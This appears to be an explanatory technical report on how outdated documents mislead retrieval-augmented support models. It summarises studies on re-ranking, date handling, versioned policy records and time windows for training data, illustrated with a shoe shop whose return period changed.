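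Many search systems use a re-ranker, a model that puts the results of a first search into a better order. An, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FRESCO*, tested 19 of them on dated Wikipedia passages, with questions about facts that had changed. When a re-ranker placed wrong passages above the right one, 84% to 98% of those passages were outdated. (The researchers had deliberately included many outdated passages, so the share could be lower in an ordinary collection.)

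The strongest re-ranker scored 66 out of 100 for how close to the top it put the right passage when the question explicitly asked for the most recent fact, and 59 when the question only implied this. Customers usually only imply it. Someone who writes "How long do I have to return shoes?" wants the current rule but has no reason to say so.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured both retrieval and answering. They built 96,124 questions from facts that had changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Their search engine held the old and new versions of each article. With ordinary keyword ranking, the first five results included a current document for 87% of the questions they tested and an outdated one for 88%. When the team lowered the scores of older documents, the share of questions with an outdated document in the first five results fell to 50%, but the share with a current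 one also fell, to 70%.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how much an outdated passage harms an answer. They gave three models one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, then added one outdated passage. The models could decline to answer, so the percentages for correct and wrong answers don't add up to 100.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
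|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

The test conditions were favorable to the models, since the prompt always contained the current answer, today's date and the date of each passage, and the instructions were to prioritize the newest information. Irrelevant text did far less damage than outdated text. When no passage was outdated, increasing the number of irrelevant passages from two to six lowered the largest model's accuracy by less than half a point.

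The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. When the prompt contained only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time with the newer one first and 75% with the older one first. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 42% and 70%. A company would therefore have to test the order on its own model.

When the search returned only outdated passages, the models tended to give confident, wrong answers. When it returned neither the current nor the outdated passage, they more often responded with "I don't know". For a support desk, a search that finds nothing can therefore be safer than one that finds an old ticket, because an operator can take over when the model doesn't give an answer. These models date from 2024, and newer ones are considerably better at using what is in their prompts.

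### Correct answers that an old document overturns

An outdated document can do harm even when the model would have answered correctly without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official guidance changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each case has a question, the current and former answers, and a dated official source for each answer. The researchers created the current and outdated documents in the same format so that only the recommendation and its date would differ.

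Their poisoning rate is

P = (correct answers that the outdated document overturns) / (correct answers without any document)

Qwen2.5-7B answered 37 of the 70 platform-policy questions correctly without help. After it received the outdated document and an instruction to follow it, 20 of those 37 answers were no longer correct, a poisoning rate of 54%. The 20 include any answers too unclear to classify. The rate excludes the other 33 questions because the model had already answered them incorrectly.

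The wording of the prompt made a large difference. In the neutral version, which gave the document only a plain heading with its year, the document overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers to the medical questions and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Adding an instruction that included the words "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation" raised those rates to 66% and 75%. In each model, 19 more answers became wrong and none became right.

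A company that uses retrieval grounding is likely to include such an instruction because it wants its own policy to override whatever the model learned in training. The fine-tuned models described earlier often failed to follow a new rule in the prompt, while these general models followed an outdated one too readily.

Models' tendency to follow retrieved documents also makes current documents useful, so dropping the instruction isn't an obvious solution. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical document instead, six open models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong, and none of their correct answers became wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers rose from 51 to 86 out of 87.

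Platform policy is the closest of the four subjects to a support desk's rules. The results there were as follows.

| Model | Correct without a document | Overturned, neutral prompt | Overturned, told to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 of 70 | 41% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 of 70 | 15% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39 of 70 | – | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51 of 70 | – | 41% |

The rates with the instruction are lower than in medicine, where the two large models reached 85% and 91%. The policy figures are also less certain. The rise for Qwen2.5-7B is five answers, and the AI judge that classified the responses matched human labels in 84% of the platform-policy cases it was checked on, compared with 92.5% overall.

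These four models are also from 2024. Ahmed and colleagues tested a newer one, GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions in each subject correctly without help. A single outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. In platform policy it overturned only 2 of 15, in software 2 of 18 and in law 12 of 46. The non-medical samples are small, and the true rate for platform policy could be anywhere from a few percent to about 40%. The study doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 did so much worse in medicine. (The full panel of twelve models, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1, answered medical questions without documents, to find out how well the models knew recent changes.)

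The poisoning rate covers only questions that a model can answer from memory, which limits how far it applies to support. No general model has memorized the shoe shop's return period. If the search retrieves only the old ticket, the model has no correct answer to compare it with and will probably repeat "30 days" more often than these rates suggest. Support for a large platform whose current rules appear all over the web is closer to the situation in the study.

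### The same document on two dates

Whether a document is outdated depends on the date that matters for the customer's case. Ahmed and colleagues therefore selected 50 cases in which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave models the same old document twice and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the recommendation was still valid on one date but not the other. The model had to judge whether the document applied and choose between the old answer and the new one.

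For the shoe shop, suppose the 30-day rule began on 1 September 2024 and ended on 28 February 2026. A prompt with dates alone might read:

> Returns policy of 1 September 2024: Customers may return shoes within 30 days. Today is 20 August 2026. Is the return period 30 days or 14 days?

For the paired prompt, the researchers would change only today's date, say to 10 January 2026, when the rule still applied. The other kind of prompt adds when the rule ended:

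> Returns policy of 1 September 2024: Customers may return shoes within 30 days. This policy applied until 28 February 2026. Today is 20 August 2026. Is the return period 30 days or 14 days?

Some prompts gave the rule's expiry date in a sentence, and others gave it in a small table. The researchers calculated each model's score by taking the percentage of answers that followed the old rule while it was valid and subtracting the percentage that followed it after it had expired. A model that always switches correctly scores 100 points, and one that ignores the change of date scores zero.

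| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the end of validity was stated, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the end of validity was given in a sentence and in all 50 when it was given in a table.

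The low scores with dates alone are partly unavoidable, because a returns policy from 2024 may well still apply in 2026 and nothing in the first prompt rules that out. A model could know from its training that a famous medical guideline had changed, but it couldn't know that the shoe shop's returns policy had. When the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Large models can do this, but the smaller models often couldn't. A company that uses a small model would do better to have ordinary software compare the dates and remove the expired document before the model reads it.

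The test was also easier than a real conversation in one way, because the new answer was always among the options. If the shop's search finds only the expired 30-day rule, the end date can stop the support model from quoting it but doesn't supply the 14-day rule. If the model can't get that rule from another source, it should pass the question to an operator.

Ahmed and colleagues asked models whether the medical documents were still current, and the answers were unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated documents as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B was uncertain about 76 of the outdated ones. Llama still used documents that it had labelled as superseded. When the researchers told it to follow the document, it failed on 35 of the 53 questions that it could answer without help. Ouyang and colleagues likewise found that models sometimes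 recognised a passage as outdated and still gave a wrong answer.

### Ranking newer documents higher

If models can't reliably ignore an old document, a company can try to keep it out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four best matches for a question and gives each a score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × u

Similarity measures how close the document's meaning is to the question's. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term, *u*, is 1 if the document contains wording about replacing an earlier one, and 0 otherwise.

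Suppose the shoe shop's collection runs from 2024 to 2026. A ticket from 2024 has a similarity of 0.8 to the customer's question, and the current returns page from March 2026 has 0.6. Neither mentions a replacement. The ticket scores 0.40 and the page scores 0.80, so the page ranks first, whereas similarity alone would have put the ticket first. But a ticket from January 2026 with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.90 and ranks above the page. The formula uses only the year, so it treats the two as equally recent, but full dates wouldn't change their order. Being two months newer would give the page an advantage of less than 0.05, while the ticket's closer match adds 0.10.

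The tests covered questions in law and medicine, each with one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with ordinary search by meaning.

| Subject and model | Ordinary search, accurate dates | Re-ranker, accurate dates | Ordinary search, no dates | Re-ranker, no dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
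| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

More than half of the answers were therefore still wrong after re-ranking. These percentages appear to cover all the questions, including those that the models couldn't answer unaided. Without dates, the improvement nearly disappeared, and in one case the result was slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four subjects. Dates can easily become incorrect. For instance, if the shop moves its help pages to a new website, the software may give every page the date of the move.

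Ranking documents by date can favour the wrong one even when the dates are accurate. The shoe shop's returns page dates from March, but a ticket from last week may show an operator making an exception and accepting a pair on day 41. A ranking that rewards recency would move that ticket closer to the top and lower the score of a rule on faulty shoes that hasn't changed in five years. Recency is therefore more useful for choosing between two versions of the same policy page than between a policy page and a support ticket.

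An and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. Adding a recency score to their base re-ranker raised its result from 62 to 78 on questions whose answers had changed, but lowered it from 61 to 40 on questions whose answers hadn't. The second set was a severe test because the researchers had given its passages random dates. They then ran an automated search for better re-ranker instructions. The instructions that worked best for changing facts scored 79 on the first set and 59 on the second, so a company may not have to lose much accuracy on stable rules.

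### Misleading dates and the newest models

A stored document can have several dates, such as when someone last revised it and when the software fetched it. The fetch date doesn't show which rule is in force, but Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) found that it can change a model's answer. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, they gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page, both with correct revision dates, and asked about a day on which the newer one was the latest available. Then they swapped the two fetch dates, so that the older version seemed to come from the exact day in the question.

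The accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 percentage points, although nothing else in the prompt changed. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. Most of the loss remained when the models were told not to choose by fetch date. The effect was much smaller when both fetch dates were months after the day the question asked about. But customers mostly ask about today, and a system that has just fetched an old page may label it with today's date.

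The accuracy of two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell by at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages, which could be chance. Oh and colleagues also invented 128 records, such as one about a company that moves its headquarters. No model could have learned these records, so they are closer to a private company's rules. Swapping their fetch dates lowered the open models' accuracy by 92 to 96 points. Both newer models answered every question correctly when set to reason at length. At the lower reasoning setting, Claude's accuracy fell by 14 points, mostly because it gave longer answers or mentioned both places. Only one of its 256 answers in the harder condition gave the old location alone.

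This is good evidence that the best current models can choose between two versions of a document when the prompt contains both with accurate revision dates. An old support ticket's date, however, shows only when the conversation took place. If the ticket is the only document in the prompt, no model can tell from it that the rule has since changed.

Oh and colleagues also tested software that chose which of the two versions to give the model. For questions about an earlier date, it selected the latest revision that existed on that date. This raised the open models' accuracy by 15 to 31 points compared with giving them both versions without fetch dates. The shoe shop could do the same for a customer who bought boots under the 30-day rule, but only if its software could identify which documents were versions of the returns policy and which date mattered for the customer's case.

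## Keeping dated versions of rules and limiting the age of training data

Software can make that choice if the company keeps a record for each version of each rule. A useful record has an identifier, the rule itself, its scope (the customers and products it covers), its effective period, its source and its successor. The shoe shop's two records for its general return period might look like this.

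| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | returns-period-1 | returns-period-2 |
| Rule | Return within 30 days of purchase | Return within 14 days of purchase |
| Scope | All shoes except recalled pairs | All shoes except recalled pairs |
| Effective period | Purchases from 1 September 2024 to 28 February 2026 | Purchases from 1 March 2026, no end date |
| Source | Returns manager's decision, 20 August 2024 | Returns manager's decision, 10 February 2026 |
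| Successor | returns-period-2 | None |

The word "purchases" matters because two dates alone don't show whether the shop should compare them with the day of purchase, the day of delivery or the day the customer asks.

de Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, specifies a similar structure for legislation. An "item", such as an article of the Brazilian constitution, keeps one identity for as long as it exists, and each state of it over time is a separate "version". A third kind of record, an "action", covers the events that change the law. An enactment produces a version, a repeal ends one, and an amendment does both. Each version links to the action that produced it and to any action that ended it, so a reader can trace where a rule came from and what replaced it. An amendment to one article leaves the versions of its neighbours alone. The shop likewise wouldn't need a new version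 of its shipping rule each time it changed the return period.

In this design, a language model works out which item a question is about, and ordinary software then finds the version for the right date. The same item and date always give the same version, unless somebody changes the data. De Martim thinks the structure could suit other fields with dated rules and clear authority. The paper specifies the system but doesn't test how well it answers questions.

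### When a rule applied and when the company recorded it

Companies sometimes record a rule change after it takes effect, so each version needs two kinds of date. Database designers call these valid time, when the rule applies, and transaction time, when the system recorded it. De Martim's lookups accept both, as the parameters "at" and "observerTime".

Suppose the 14-day rule applied to purchases from 1 March, but nobody entered it until 5 March. On 3 March, a customer who had bought boots the day before asked about returns. The operator looked up the rule and answered "30 days". There are now two sensible questions about the rule for a purchase on 2 March:

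- With 3 March as the observer time, the answer is 30 days, which is what the operator could have found.
- With today as the observer time, the answer is 14 days, which is the rule that the shop had adopted.

The first answer explains the operator's reply. If the shop trains a model on this conversation, the input should include that answer so that the input and the reply agree. The second answer is the actual policy, although the customer may still have a claim based on what the operator wrote.

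A company can also know about a rule before it applies, as with the invented bank's cash-machine fee described earlier. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes software that checks AI agents' actions against company rules and keeps the date a source became available separate from the date it applies. The software can also rerun old cases under a proposed rule and list the decisions that would change. The shop could have used such a list before the 14-day rule took effect to see which recent returns it would have refused under the rule.

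### Old rules that still govern new requests

A customer bought boots on 20 February 2026 and asks on 12 March, 20 days later, to return them. The earlier 30-day rule was in effect at the time of purchase, so the customer has until 22 March, even though the newest rule would exclude the return. Another customer who bought boots on 2 March and asks on 22 March, also 20 days later, cannot return them because the newest rule applies. If the shop had deleted the 30-day rule on 1 March, its support model would have given some customers wrong answers until the end of the month.

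Language models can apply the wrong version of a rule even when they know both versions. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases that courts decided between 2022 and 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then named the legal provisions that applied. The score was the number of provisions that both the model and the court chose, divided by the number that either chose. A provision counted as a match only if the version was also the same.

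All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the older statutes. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of errors, weighted by case, came from citing the new code where an older statute applied. A lack of legal knowledge doesn't explain these errors well, because the models identified which version a provision came from at least 88% of the time and correctly answered more than 80% of questions about when each version applies.

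Extra reasoning helped less than a short reminder to consider when events happened and whether a law applies retroactively. On the older cases, the reminder raised GPT-5.4's score from 24% to 42% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from under 15% to 47%, both at their high reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 1% to 11% at its highest setting. Newer models may do better, and choosing between two return periods is much simpler than applying a civil code. Still, a support model's instructions should require it to establish the purchase date before choosing a rule.

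A new version sometimes applies to older events too. Chinese courts can apply the new code to earlier events where, for instance, it protects people's rights better. Similarly, if the shop extended its return period to 60 days, it might give earlier customers the longer period. Software can't determine this by comparing dates, so whoever adopts the rule has to record whether it covers earlier events.

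### Choosing among current and historical documents

*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem, using the procedures of a large payments company. Its 50 tasks share 789 documents and 601 business tools, and a simulated customer answers the agent's questions and approves payments. The documents include both current and historical guidance, with scopes, versions and effective periods. The historical guidance can be a distraction, but it may also still apply. For example, an expired insurance policy may cover an incident that happened before it expired.

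In one task, the agent has to sort out superseded instructions from buyers to reconcile a company's September receipts, and complete another company's account application with evidence that is valid on the day of the review. Agents can also misjudge a document's scope. In a task about tax payments, the search ranked a document for a different product first because its wording matched, and the agent opened it.

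A run counts as a success only if the agent reaches the customer's goal, meets the requirements along the way and causes no prohibited side effects. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 40% of tasks.

The benchmark doesn't separately score whether agents choose the governing rule, and agents also failed for other reasons, such as letting an account fall below a required reserve. The closest evidence is a comparison using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Giving the model the applicable documents directly raised its success rate from 43.3% to 50.0%, while telling it everything the customer knew at the start raised the rate to 70.0%. Finding the right document was therefore a smaller obstacle for this model than getting the facts from the customer and keeping track of them. For example, an agent that has both of the shop's return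 rules still can't choose between them if it never asks when the customer bought the boots.

Search software can also use effective periods to rank documents. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, measure how far the date in a question, *t*, lies from a rule's effective period, which runs from *s* to *e*:

Δ = 0 if s ≤ t ≤ e, and otherwise min(|t − s|, |t − e|)

For the boots bought on 20 February, the distance is zero for the 30-day rule and nine days for the 14-day rule, so this measure favours the older rule. If the software instead used 12 March, the day the customer asked, the distances would be 12 days and zero, and the measure would favour the wrong rule. The full method adds comparisons with the dates when the question and document entered the system, and combines the result with similarity in meaning.

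The team tested it on 12,000 artificial questions about successive versions of laws, university regulations, company policies and terms of service. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how high the right documents ranked among the first five results. All four methods start from the same keyword search.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.209 |
| Remove documents whose effective period doesn't fit | 0.168 |
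| Rank by distance and similarity | 0.282 |
| Remove documents using the correct dates | 0.332 |

Removing documents by date did worse than ignoring dates altogether, but it did best when the software had the correct dates. This suggests that the filter failed because it had poor information about dates. A company that records the effective period when it adopts a rule avoids having to extract it from prose later. (The low scores also show that the benchmark is hard, and the documents are synthetic.)

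### How much a time window removes

If the shop has no version records, it can still set a time window, which limits how old conversations in the training data can be. Applied at the end of August 2026, a window would reduce the shop's 24-month archive as follows.

| Window | Conversations | Under the 30-day rule | With an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12,000 | 9,000 (75%) | 600 (5%) |
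| 12 months | 6,000 | 3,000 (50%) | 300 (5%) |
| 6 months | 3,000 | 0 | 150 (5%) |

The six-month window removes almost all mentions of the superseded 30-day rule, though a few operators will have correctly quoted 30 days in March to people who bought shoes in February. The window doesn't change the share of improvised exceptions, because operators kept making them after the rule changed.

If conversations arrive at a steady rate and a rule changed *m* months ago, the share of conversations from the last *w* months that fall under the old rule is (*w* − *m*)/*w*, provided *w* is longer than *m*. A fixed window therefore works worst just after a change. One month after the shop's change, 83% of the conversations in a six-month window would have fallen under the old rule. The new rule would have become more common than the old one only after three months.

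The six-month window also discards 75% of the archive. A question that comes up once in 3,000 conversations would appear about four times in the full archive and once in the window. If such questions arrive at random, there is a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that the window contains none, compared with 2% (e⁻⁴) for the full archive. These estimates don't apply to seasonal questions, because a window from March to August has no conversations from the weeks after Christmas, when people return presents.

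Limiting the age of the data is harder when there are several rules. If the shop had also changed its shipping charge two months ago, a window that excluded both old rules would contain only 1,000 conversations. It would also exclude older answers about faulty shoes, even though that rule hasn't changed in years.

Researchers in other fields have faced the same trade-off. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (2024) reviews earlier work on retraining deployed models and reports that either a full history or a sliding window can work better, depending on the case. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) warns that behaviour in discarded examples may reappear and that a window can leave rare types underrepresented. A window also changes both the age and the amount of data. *Automated Issue Assignment* (2021), which studies how to send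 software faults to the right team, tests the two separately, training on single months of different ages in one test and on growing amounts of data in another. A company could run the same tests on its own archive before choosing a window.

### Two help desks with old tickets

*FRAGATA*, a supercomputing centre's ticket search system, sets no age limit on the 20 years of tickets it covers, and it adds new material weekly. Each piece of text carries the date of its last update, which can be used for filtering. This date can mislead, since a ticket from 2009 might look recent if somebody added a note to it last year. None of the ranking adjustments described depends on age. The developers consider it a success that the system finds old tickets the previous search missed, but their results so far are only qualitative.

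At Purdue, Barezi and colleagues left out 19,714 tickets from 2016 to 2023, more than half of the total, because many concerned retired hardware and documentation that no longer existed. They used 15,268 tickets from 2023 onwards. They divided the tickets at a change of ticketing software, a convenient cutoff that may not match the dates when any rules changed.

The age limit dealt with the retired machines, but the newer tickets still contained one-off actions that had to be cleaned up separately. A language model rewrote staff actions, such as raising a user's storage quota, as instructions for requesting them. Text patterns then removed another 632 answers, 4.7% of those left, that still claimed an action had been taken or reported a temporary state. An earlier set of patterns had let about 3% through.

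The study doesn't show whether leaving out the old tickets improved the answers, because Barezi and colleagues didn't train a model on those tickets for comparison and drew their test questions from the same period as the training data. They did test another protection against ageing tickets, preferring the current user guides when guides and tickets disagreed on a concrete fact. The combined answers scored 2.66 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.20 for the fine-tuned model alone. But the AI judges compared every answer with what staff had written in a ticket, so a correct answer from the guides could lose points for being different. As a next step, the team suggests having the ticket tool retrieve recent tickets.

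### Keeping old conversations without their old rules

A company with good records may not need to discard so much. It could label each conversation with its date or policy version, hide the values that change, or remove only the conversations that a policy change affects. Nobody seems to have compared these methods on support archives, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of news articles, encyclopedia text and program code.

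*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of labelling training texts with their year. A model trained on undated news from several years mixed old and new facts. Putting the year in front of each text raised the model's score on questions about 2010 to 2018 from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100. Nine separate models, one for each year, scored 28.5. Updating the labelled model with new data took one-thirtieth as many steps as retraining from scratch and didn't damage what it had learned about earlier years.

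The gain in accuracy was small, and *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on an administrative reform in Vietnam, cites similarly small gains from putting the current date in a model's prompt. A date label also relies on the model having learned which rule went with which date, so it can't help with a rule that the shop adopts after training. Providing the text of the rule can help with new rules, which is one reason Jiang and colleagues keep each old example together with the SOP then in force.

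A further step is to hide the values themselves during training. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, inserted database lookups into Wikipedia text and left the returned facts out of the training loss. Training therefore taught the model to look up a person's birth date but did little to make it memorise the date. When a model with 382 million parameters wrote biographies, its factual precision was 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the same model without lookups and 34.0% for a model about 18 times its size. The researchers could also make the model forget a fact, without further training, by removing it from the database.

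For the shop, the old reply would become "You have [return period] to send them back", and the database would fill in the current value, 14 days. This could keep thousands of old conversations useful, but it wouldn't fix replies that apply an old rule without stating it. An operator who wrote "You bought them 20 days ago, so that's fine" was applying the 30-day rule, and hiding a value wouldn't change "that's fine". The method would also leave in the return that an operator accepted on day 41. The experiment used small models trained from scratch on simple facts, so it's uncertain how well the approach would work for fine-tuning on policies.

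The third option is to remove only the conversations that a rule change affects. In de Martim's design, one lookup lists every rule version that a given decision ended. The shop can use that list to find the conversations to remove, if it has linked each conversation to the rules that conversation relies on. Suppose 6,000 of the 9,000 older conversations state or apply the return period, and the other 3,000 are about labels, sizes and late refunds. Removing those 6,000 leaves 6,000 conversations in total, twice as many as the six-month window keeps, including some from the weeks after Christmas.

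Replies like "that's fine" are the hardest to find. If the shop found 95% of the affected conversations, 300 would remain. If two-thirds of the newer conversations, or 2,000, also involve the return period, the old rule's share of the relevant examples would fall from 75% to 13%. "14 days" would then be the most likely answer, though the model could still give the old one fairly often.

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) applies a related idea to models that have already learned outdated program functions. It targets only those functions and uses a separate set of examples, five times as large, to check that the model handles other functions as before. After removing the old return period and retraining, the shoe shop could run a similar check by asking both the old and new models about shipping, sizes and faulty shoes, and looking into any answer that had changed.
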